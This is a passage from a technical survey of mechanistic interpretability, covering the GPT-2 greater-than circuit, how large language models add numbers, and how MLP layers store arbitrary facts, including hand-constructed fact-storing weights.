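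The circuit covers level 1 of the four-level scale and part of level 2. We know that the start year goes in and a preference for later years comes out, but not which features carry the start year. The neuron patterns cover the output half of level 3. The reading doesn't reach level 4, because nobody has derived the activations from the weights, and the explanation alone doesn't give an error bound or a replacement.

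### Other prompts that use the circuit

The circuit also works on some other prompts. Hanna and colleagues tested it on these by disabling everything else:

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

For the number sequence, adding MLP layer 7 and two more heads raised recovery to 90.3%.

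GPT-2 also uses the circuit on some prompts where it gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the next number should be smaller than YY, but the circuit makes GPT-2 predict larger ones. GPT-2 makes the same mistake with years BC. The circuit even produces rising numbers after short random sequences that don't call for a comparison. Yet GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit for "17YY is smaller than 17", where it would give a correct answer, and repeats YY instead.

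These results don't show whether GPT-2 has learned a general rule about order. The MLP layers might contain a lookup table of which years come after which, and attention might select the entry to look up. Hanna and colleagues consider this possible and place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

### Later tests of the circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to the circuit, and it failed all of them. A circuit passes the first if it does better than the full network about as often as it does worse. It passes the second if removing it leaves a network whose performance is unrelated to the original's, and the third if it contains no unnecessary connections. None of the four circuits they tested from trained networks passed all three. The failures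 show that the circuit's boundaries are approximate, but they don't overturn the evidence that MLP layers 8 to 11 matter.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked the connections without patching, by tracing how much each component contributes to the input of later ones. The results supported most of the connections once they excluded layer 0, which contributes heavily to everything. For example, MLP layer 8 was the largest contributor to layer 9. But it ranked only 27th among the contributors to layer 11, and head 8.8 ranked 31st among those to layer 8. A large contribution isn't necessarily causal, so this evidence complements path patching but can't replace it.

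Other researchers have looked for better units than neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaced MLP layer 10 with a transcoder. A handful of its units achieved most of what required many more neurons, though even the full transcoder performed worse than the original layer. The most important units are active for a range of start years and raise the scores of the years that follow. Some of their connections to two-digit numbers through head 9.1 are visible in the weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead split the MLP output matrices into sparse units. Of the six highly ranked units it examined, four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, but the paper didn't derive an algorithm.

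Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies the same year task in the same model, using transcoders whose units can write to several layers, and finds a messier mechanism than the original account. One unit raises years above about 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. A fourth raises even numbers after an odd start year, and a fifth favours multiples of 5. The narrow units look like entries in a lookup table, but Goodfire chose all the units using a single prompt with the start year 1711, so it is unsurprising that some respond only to years near 11. The units are also part of a substitute network, not GPT-2 itself.

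### A result cited as more complete than it is

Hanna and colleagues' study is often cited as a more complete explanation than it is. Goodfire calls the mechanism "known" in its title but "partially reverse-engineered" in its text. In a caption, Goodfire also describes three of the original neurons as showing clear greater-than behaviour, although Hanna and colleagues stressed that no single neuron does. Even the conference poster for *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* says that performance "remains the same" when everything outside the circuit is patched, while the paper reports a drop from 81.7% to 72.7%.

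Some later descriptions of the circuit also differ from the original. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) attributes six heads to Hanna and colleagues' circuit, but they never included four of them. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) calls head 9.1 the "comparison head", but in the original account that head supplies the start year and the MLP layers do the comparing. In the pruning study's own measurements, MLP layers 9, 10 and 8 had the largest direct effects, which agrees with the original account.

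Such errors matter more when researchers use a published explanation as an answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, graded AI agents on whether they could reproduce human explanations of six circuits, including this one. They warn that the human explanations can be incomplete.

### Comparing two numbers in a larger model

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence about the number directions in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, a newer study of a larger model. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, for the larger of two numbers. The numbers also lie along a curve in its activations, but changing a single direction was enough to change the answer predictably.

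One attention head copies the first number to the second number's position, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in MLP layer 14 then respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and neurons in layer 15 combine these responses into a signal for which number is larger. When Hindupur and colleagues held just 12 of these neurons fixed, changing the number directions had much less effect on the answer.

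This resembles the partial patterns in GPT-2, with better evidence for what the neurons read, but it doesn't fill the gap in the GPT-2 account because the model and task are different. Hindupur and colleagues also found the important neurons by intervention, and they don't claim the model needs this route to answer correctly.

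## Interventions in larger language models: addition

Language models with billions of parameters learn to add two-digit numbers as a by-product of predicting text. Several teams have searched these models for circles and neurons like those in small modular-addition networks. The teams mostly agree that the models represent numbers partly as waves, but disagree about whether the MLP layers run one algorithm on those waves or apply many separate rules.

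### Numbers on circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, where the period is how far you count before a wave repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because we write numbers in base 10, and a straight line for the steady drift in the activations as numbers grow. In their formula, the activation for the number a is, up to a constant,

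a · v + Σ_T [cos(2πa/T) c_T + sin(2πa/T) s_T], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where v, c_T and s_T are fixed vectors. They call this shape a generalised helix. The number 17, for example, sits at position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on the circle of period 5, position 7 on the circle of period 10 and position 17 on the circle of period 100.

To test the helix formula on a sum a + b, they ran GPT-J on the same sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the formula's value for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. The largest average rise at any layer was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation for a and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

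The circles may also explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74% were off by exactly 10. If an answer's score is the sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of its angle from the correct position, the right answer scores 4, an answer 10 away scores 3.81, and an answer 1 away scores 1.12. Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked for signs that the errors came from failing to carry a digit, and found none.

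### What the MLP layers do in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models use the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the waves for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into waves in a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn those into logits.

They then held all but the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the total, at their average activations. GPT-J still got 80% of the prompts right. They fitted each neuron's pre-activation with a formula made of a, b, a + b and waves in all three, which takes 27 numbers per neuron. Replacing the real pre-activations with the values from these formulas kept about 75% of the performance.

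This is good evidence about what the neurons read, but not about how they create the waves in a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that "we do not know the exact mechanism". The pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, so the evidence doesn't distinguish it from the clock algorithm. Their account is at level 2.

The formula for a + b worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because its MLP layers are gated. A gated neuron has two read vectors, g and u, and adds

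SiLU(g · x) (u · x) w

to the residual stream x, where w is its write vector and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Such a neuron can multiply two inputs directly, whereas the small ReLU networks had to build products out of sums.

### A shared addition module in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not go halfway round a 12-month circle, even though *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months on circles.

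They first searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that hold the starting month, the number of months to add (the offset), or the answer. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from another prompt should change the starting month used in the calculation and nothing else. Just before layer 18's MLP, swapping the starting point or the offset in this way worked in 93–99% of tests on questions about months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer now worked. This locates the addition in one MLP layer, which is level 1.

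The next experiment copied the answer subspace from a month question into a plain sum. In over 60% of cases, Llama then output the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never output a month. Questions whose answer was March led to 3 or 15, depending on the month question's total, so the model had not yet wrapped the total around at 12. Copying in the other direction, from plain sums to questions about months, weekdays or hours, gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

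Llama's accuracy also fits this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. A rotation on a 12-month circle would handle both kinds of question the same way. Even when the model named the wrong month, the copied subspace produced the right sum in 63% of tests, so many of its errors arise after the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers convert the sum to a month.

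### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose write vectors lie largely within the answer subspace for plain addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer, using a cut-off chosen by eye. Each neuron's activation varies periodically with the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its write vector points into the plane that holds the wave of the same period.

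The table shows accuracy when only these neurons were active in the MLP layer, and when only these neurons were set to zero. The questions about hours, months and weekdays add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |

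All other layers ran as usual, so the table doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add on their own. For plain addition, keeping only these neurons did the most damage when both numbers were large. The cut-off probably missed some neurons with long periods.

In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one read vector mainly for the hour, a, and the other mainly for the number of hours to add, b. In one neuron of period 5, the first factor is large when a is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when b is 1, 6, 11 and so on. If both factors were pure waves, their product would contain a wave in a + b, as addition requires, and another in a − b, which would have to cancel across neurons as in Gromov's construction. However, SiLU(z) equals z/2 plus a symmetric remainder, so only half of the neuron's output is a product of this kind, and the other half adds further waves.

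Feucht and colleagues show the result of this addition for single prompts. For "four hours after 18:00", they multiplied each neuron's write vector by its activation and summed the results within each group. The totals for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed roughly to the positions of 22. But they measured the activations rather than deriving the cancellation from the weights. For plain sums such as "18+4=", all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both factors, so a simple product of two waves fits that task less well.

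As in the small networks, the short periods help separate answers that one circle separates poorly. A position on the circle of period 100 identifies any number below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart there. They are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. When Feucht and colleagues set just the two neurons of period 2 to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

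### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer. They trained linear readouts of the waves in a + b on plain sums only, then used the readouts' directions to change the sum during other tasks. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so moving the point on each circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the probability moved to the intended answers in all four tasks.

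However, steering required circles ten times larger than in normal runs. Goodfire's summary of its own work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Even at this strength, steering mostly failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The test shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that circles of normal size determine the answer by themselves. The copying experiments are better evidence for a shared sum because they used activations from normal runs.

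In the copying experiments, Monday behaved like the number 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by studying individual neurons. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. By swapping activations between prompts, they found that a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position and the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer.

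In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each arithmetic operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the plot with a list of simple rules, such as ones about a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its write vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues found that 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule, and they call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

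To test the rules, they deleted all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Deleting neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt also did more damage than deleting the same number of neurons that matched other rules. So the rules a neuron matches predict which sums it matters for.

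The rules don't specify exactly how much each neuron contributes. Nikankin and colleagues expected Llama to answer incorrectly where too few rules applied. The prompts it got wrong actually had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but these neurons raised the right answer's logit less in total. A list of rules without the size of each neuron's effect therefore can't predict the errors. A neuron also needed only a 60% overlap with a rule to count as a match, and the researchers wrote the list of rules themselves.

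### Lookup units for pairs of digits

Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder whose units can write to several layers. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths that together give 95. One combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other has a unit that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and this unit helps activate units for sums ending in 5.

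The unit for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. It is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes are counted from 1959, where the year must be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

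The intervention shows that the last digit depends on this signal. But the units belong to the transcoder, not the model. Since only a few of them are active at a time, the transcoder may also use separate table entries where the original neurons compute the result together.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the neurons that follow narrow rules work the same way when the format changes. They gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the late-layer neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The 8B model kept almost all of its performance on addition and subtraction when all late-layer neurons except these shared ones were held at their average values.

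Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. That is plausible, but the successful run had already computed the answer and many of the copied neurons respond to the result, so the experiment may mostly show that the last layers can use an answer from any format.

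Individual neurons were less consistent. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same rule types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. However, for addition, the sets of rule types that a neuron matched in two formats overlapped by 83% on average.

### One algorithm or many rules

| Study | Main model | Units | What it explains of the MLP layers |
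|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 neurons | Which waves the neurons read, and which layers build the sum |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 neurons in one layer | Which wave each neuron writes, and partly what it reads |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 200 neurons in each of 16 layers | When each neuron is active, and which answers it raises |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder units | The steps in a substitute for the layers |

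All four accounts include signals that repeat with the last digit and some coarser signal for the number's size. They differ on how the MLP layers combine these signals. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one trigonometric method, while Nikankin and colleagues treat waves as only part of a larger collection of rules. The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J.

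Some of the disagreement may come from the level of description. A neuron that computes ReLU(cos(2π(s − 45)/100) − 0.8), where s is the sum, is active for sums from 35 to 55 and from 135 to 155, which looks like a rule about ranges. A similar neuron with a period of 10, a threshold of 0.9 and a centre of 5 is active only for sums ending in 5, which looks like a rule about remainders. Conversely, ten rules, one for each possible last digit, can produce an exact wave if each outputs its digit's position on a circle. A table of the 55 unordered digit pairs can do the same. The neurons in a layer could therefore each follow a narrow rule while together they add waves.

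This doesn't make the accounts equivalent. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and nobody has shown that waves explain multiplication or division in these models. Even for addition, a single algorithm should produce a regular relation between the vectors a neuron reads with and the vector it writes, like the relation between phases in the small networks. The groups in Llama's layer 18 are small enough to check for this relation, since the group with period 5, for example, has only six neurons.

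None of these studies derives an MLP layer's output from its weights or bounds the error of its own description. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their formulas to measured pre-activations, and Feucht and colleagues kept the real neurons when testing whether 28 were enough. Feucht and colleagues come closest to level 3, because they compared the neurons' read and write vectors with the subspaces for the inputs and the answer. But they found those subspaces by training on the model's behaviour, and their description does not specify the weights of the 28 neurons.

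## Lookup tables: failed readings and weights written by hand

The explanations of modular addition and group composition are much shorter than the tables of answers because those tables follow rules. Much of what a language model knows does not. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a model can only memorise the connection. A task of this kind is a lookup: an arbitrary map from combinations of inputs to labels, in which knowing some entries doesn't help with the others. (The digit-pair units in Claude 3.5 Haiku also work like table entries, but their contents follow from arithmetic.)

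### Why separate effects cannot store a lookup

Suppose a network has to store four facts. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are real basketball players, and the other two players are invented.

| | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | basketball | football |
| Tim | football | basketball |

Suppose also that each name has its own separate effect on the output. The basketball logit minus the football logit is then f(first name) + g(last name). This has to be positive for the two basketball players and negative for the two football players. But

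[f(Michael) + g(Jordan)] + [f(Tim) + g(Duncan)] = [f(Michael) + g(Duncan)] + [f(Tim) + g(Jordan)].

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of f and g works.

A single neuron has the same problem if it reads the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector. If it is on for both basketball players, it must also be on for at least one of the football players.

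Using one neuron per person avoids the problem. Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the last name is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(m + j − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. But large language models probably know more facts than they have neurons, so the facts have to share neurons, in superposition.

### Random facts have no shorter description

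Suppose we have 1,000 name pairs in a fixed order and each pair gets one of 16 labels at random. Listing the labels takes 4 bits per pair, or 4,000 bits. There are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ such lists, but fewer than 2³⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 3,990 bits. So fewer than one list in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits, whatever language we write it in.

By the same counting, a network whose weights hold 8 bits each needs at least 500 weights to store any such list. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, prove more generally that the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log V, where F is the number of facts and V is the number of possible labels.

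A full explanation of a network that memorises random facts therefore has to include the list of facts, or something just as long. But the storage scheme, the recipe that turns a list of facts into weights, could still be short, and someone who knew it could write the weights for any list.

### Athletes in Pythia

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah at Google DeepMind looked for such a scheme in Pythia 2.8B, a smaller relative of the Pythia model in the previous section. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model should continue with "basketball". They used prompts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

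They first isolated the part of the model that identifies an athlete's sport. For two-token names, attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the position of the last name, where the residual stream then holds roughly the sum of two vectors. After MLP layers 2 to 6 process this sum, a linear readout can recover the sport. With nearly everything else disabled, these five layers (about 50,000 neurons) identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, a level 2 result.

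For level 3, the team first considered the simplest scheme in which facts share neurons. Each neuron would detect certain combinations of first and last name by itself, as in the ReLU example above, and output all the facts the model stores about those people. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Three tests counted against this scheme.

If every neuron worked directly from the names, the five layers would not need one another's outputs. The team replaced what one layer passes to another with its average value, and performance dropped noticeably, especially when the connection came from layer 2. The drop alone is weak evidence against neurons working directly from the names, because layer 2 might change the names' vectors in a fixed way that later layers depend on.

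The scheme also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and removed neurons one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only moderately correlated pair was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

The last test measured where the two names combine. For a given neuron, take

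(average for Michael Jordan) − (average for other Jordans) − (average for other Michaels) + (average for everyone else).

This amount is 0 if the names have separate effects and 1 for a perfect detector like the one above. If the neurons combined the names, all of it would arise in the GELU. For the neurons that most directly affect the sport, the median share arising there was only about 23%, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining. The team didn't want to rely heavily on this result because the experiment involved many subjective choices.

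### Hash and lookup

In the second scheme, early layers would scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, much as a hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. A later neuron could then detect baseball players by using the sum of their scrambled vectors as its input weights. This solves the four-fact problem because the vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan have almost nothing in common after scrambling. A layer with random weights should be able to do the scrambling reasonably well.

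| What the scheme predicts | What the team found |
|---|---|
| The scrambling layers contain no readable information about the sport | A linear readout improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5 |
| These layers treat real athletes and made-up names alike | MLP outputs were larger for real athletes |
| The outputs are no longer sums of separate effects of the names | MLP outputs were mostly 60–70% of the way to losing this structure |

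The first two results rule out pure scrambling. The third supports a weaker hypothesis, in which early layers both scramble the names and store some facts. The team thought this hypothesis might be partly true but found it extremely hard to test because it makes so few predictions.

One neuron did look like part of a lookup. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Holding it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies information already in the residual stream, but it still separated the two groups 83% of the time after the team removed the relevant directions from its read vector. On Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

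The team spent the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work on the project and, by its own account, "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal. One weakness of the design was that 1,500 facts are very few for 50,000 neurons, which must store much besides athletes' sports.

### Pairs of integers

The failure might have been due to the complexity of a real language model. The athlete task is also not pure memorisation, since the last name alone predicts the sport better than chance. The team therefore trained small networks, with one or two MLP layers, to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. They knew every fact in these networks and could generate as much data as they wanted.

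These networks were no easier to interpret. The team found no small sets of important neurons and no meaningful intermediate states. They never published the experiments because the results were all negative, but these results are more informative than those from Pythia. They suggest that memorisation is hard to interpret even in a network that does nothing else.

In a later part of *Fact Finding*, the Google DeepMind team argues that we should have expected this. An algorithm that follows a general rule must compute the quantities the rule uses, such as a + b, and we can look for these inside the network. When the facts are random, only the identity of an input helps determine its label. We can always describe each neuron as a lookup table, with entries such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the output as a sum of these tables. This description is exact but doesn't explain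 why the tables add up to the right answers.

The argument makes meaningful intermediate steps unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a short storage scheme. The team accepts this, noting for example that each neuron might be a weak, independent predictor of the label, with the network adding up thousands of predictions. They knew of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses.

Many real tasks mix rules and memorisation. English plurals usually take an "s", but a model has to memorise "children". For such tasks, we can hope to find the rule in the weights even if the exceptions remain unreadable.

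### A challenge to write the weights by hand

In 2026, two researchers took the opposite approach. They argued that if we understood how networks store facts, we should be able to write weights that store as many facts as trained weights do. They made this a public challenge. Entrants may use formulas, greedy procedures or even ridge regression (a standard way of fitting linear weights), but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser.

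In their task, a network reads two tokens and outputs the label randomly assigned to that pair. To find out which parts of a one-layer transformer store these facts, the researchers trained versions with and without each part and measured how many facts each version could learn. Adding an MLP layer had by far the largest effect, raising the number by 60% to 373% depending on the other parts. Learned attention usually did worse than constant attention, which just adds the two tokens' vectors. Learned attention can do everything constant attention can, so the shortfall must come from difficulties in training.

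They therefore reduced the network to one ReLU layer. Each neuron has one weight for every possible first token and one for every possible second token, and adds the two that apply. ReLU is applied to this sum, and the neuron's write weights map the result directly to the logits. The network has fewer neurons than possible tokens, so it cannot use a separate neuron for each token.

### Storing facts in silent neurons

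Their construction gives each label a set of neurons that are all off for every fact with that label. Each neuron has a write weight of −1 for its own labels and 0 for the rest. The right label's logit is then exactly 0, and a wrong label's logit is negative if at least one of its neurons is on.

A label's neurons are silent on its own facts because a silent neuron always contributes exactly 0. If they were active instead, their strengths could differ, and a wrong label with a few very active neurons could beat the right one.

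To set a neuron's input weights, the procedure lists all the facts for which the neuron must be off. It gives a weight of −1 to the most common first tokens and the most common second tokens in the list. If neither token of a listed fact got −1, both get 0. All other tokens get 1, so that the neuron is on as often as possible for other inputs. Every listed fact then has a pre-activation of 0 or less.

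The four facts above show how this works. One neuron per label isn't enough, because a neuron that is silent on Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also be silent on one of the other two. With two neurons per label, the weights can be:

| Neuron | Label | Michael | Tim | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basketball | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | basketball | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | football | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
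| 4 | football | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For Michael Jordan, the pre-activations are 1 − 1 = 0, −1 + 1 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and −1 − 1 = −2. Only neuron 3 is on, and it lowers the football logit to −2. The other names work the same way:

| Input | Neurons 1 to 4 after ReLU | Basketball logit | Football logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Tim Duncan | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Michael Duncan | 2, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
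| Tim Jordan | 0, 2, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

Using four neurons to store four facts saves no neurons. In larger networks, each neuron serves several labels, and no two labels have exactly the same set of neurons. Errors arise when all of a wrong label's neurons are silent. For example, suppose there are 64 labels with 10 neurons each, and each of a wrong label's neurons is silent half the time, independently of the others. Then all ten are silent with probability 1/1,024, so an average of about 0.06 wrong labels (63/1,024) tie with the right one on each input. Using more neurons per label makes a tie less likely if the neurons stay equally active, but each neuron then serves more labels and so is silent on more inputs. The researchers tried different set sizes and kept the best.

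### How close the construction comes

The researchers enlarged the whole network in proportion to its width d and measured how many facts it could store with at least 90% accuracy. This number grew roughly as d^1.97 for trained networks and d^1.93 for hand-coded ones. Doubling the width multiplied the number of facts by about 3.9 in trained networks and 3.8 in hand-coded ones, while the number of weights grew fourfold. But at any given size, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded ones.

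When the researchers required every answer to be right, the construction did worse. At one size it stored about 1/27 as many facts as a trained network, and the gap widened as the networks grew.

They also kept the hand-written input weights and trained only the output weights. These networks stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained ones at both levels of accuracy, but clearly more than networks with random input weights. So the hand-written input weights are useful, and at 90% accuracy the simple −1 output weights account for a factor of nearly three in the original gap.

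The trained networks don't seem to use this scheme. Their facts appear to depend on patterns of active neurons rather than silent ones. When the researchers trained a network on only as many facts as the hand-coded one could store, its input weights did cluster around a negative value, zero and a positive value. But in networks trained on as many facts as they could hold, the weights were much more spread out.

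### One table entry per weight

The researchers also have a far more efficient construction for a slightly wider layer, with one neuron more than there are possible tokens. It stores a label for every pair of tokens. The first token switches off all but one of the neurons, apart from the extra one, which is always on. The second token then sets the remaining neuron's activation to the number of the correct label, ℓ. The logit of label c is

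2cℓ − c² = ℓ² − (c − ℓ)²,

which is highest when c = ℓ. If ℓ is 3, labels 1 to 4 score 5, 8, 9 and 8. The term 2cℓ comes from the active neuron and −c² from the extra one.

In this network, the weight from the second token b to neuron a is the table entry for the pair (a, b). We understand the network completely, but it has only two active neurons per fact, and its designers doubt that training would ever produce it.

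Dugan and colleagues use a similar idea for gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input. In their simplest case, the input for the pair (i, j) has 1 in coordinate i, −1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. The first reading of neuron p is ReLU(xₚ), so only neuron i is on. Neuron i's second reading multiplies the −1 in coordinate j by a stored weight. If that weight is the negative of the desired output, the neuron returns that output exactly.

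For more general inputs, they choose the first set of read vectors at random. Each output is then a linear function of the remaining read weights, so storing F numbers means solving F linear equations. With at least F weights to adjust, the equations have a solution for almost any set of inputs.

A language model has to output a vector instead of a single number, and the right label's vector must have the largest dot product with that output. Storing all d coordinates for each of the F facts would take about dF weights. Dugan and colleagues store a compressed version with far fewer coordinates, which the output matrix expands. Random compression roughly preserves dot products, so the number of coordinates only has to grow with log V, unless the label vectors are tightly clustered. The total number of weights is then proportional to F log V, which is within a constant factor of the lower bound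 from counting.

The constant is still large, and in their experiments trained layers needed about 20 times fewer parameters than constructed ones. Training the compression and expansion steps instead of constructing them reduced the gap to a factor of about 4. The two researchers behind the challenge tried adapting this construction to their own task, and in early tests it beat both of their versions but still did much worse than training. They also considered it very unlike anything gradient descent would learn.

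### Recall by similarity

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler recipe for gated layers that requires no equations to solve. They choose all the read vectors at random. If φ(x) is the resulting list of activations for input x, the output matrix is a sum over the stored facts, and the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ [φ(kᵢ) · φ(x)],

where kᵢ is the input vector for fact i and vᵢ its label vector. The layer compares x with every stored input and adds up the labels, weighted by similarity. Systems like this are known as Hebbian memories.

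Each activation is a product of two random readings, so the similarity is approximately (kᵢ · x)², and squaring the dot product solves the four-fact problem. Suppose the four name vectors are perpendicular, and each person's input is the sum of two of them, scaled to length 1. Then Michael Jordan's input has a dot product of 1 with itself, ½ with Michael Duncan's, ½ with Tim Jordan's and 0 with Tim Duncan's.

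| Similarity | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 + 0 = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |
| Squared dot product | 1 + 0 = 1 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |

Without the square, the labels tie, as they must when the names have separate effects. With it, the right answer wins.

As the number of facts grows, the small similarities to all the other stored inputs add up. Garcia and colleagues prove that if the vectors point in random directions, the right label's lead is at least

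1 − C √(F log F / md),

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the input vectors and C is a constant. The layer has about 3md weights, so the number of weights again only has to grow as F log F. (Here the number of labels grows with the number of facts.) A positive lead is enough for a layer on its own. Inside a transformer, attention delivers a slightly wrong version of the input, so the lead has to be large enough to tolerate the error.

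The constructed layers needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones, according to *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the group's own summary of the work. That gap is smaller than the one for Dugan and colleagues' construction.

### What a construction proves

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer is a Hebbian memory, which sounds like a result about trained networks. The theorem rewrites the layer's output as a sum over its own outputs on the stored inputs, weighted by an adjusted similarity:

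MLP(x) = (1/F) Σᵢ MLP(kᵢ) [φ(kᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(x)], where S = (1/F) Σᵢ φ(kᵢ) φ(kᵢ)ᵀ.

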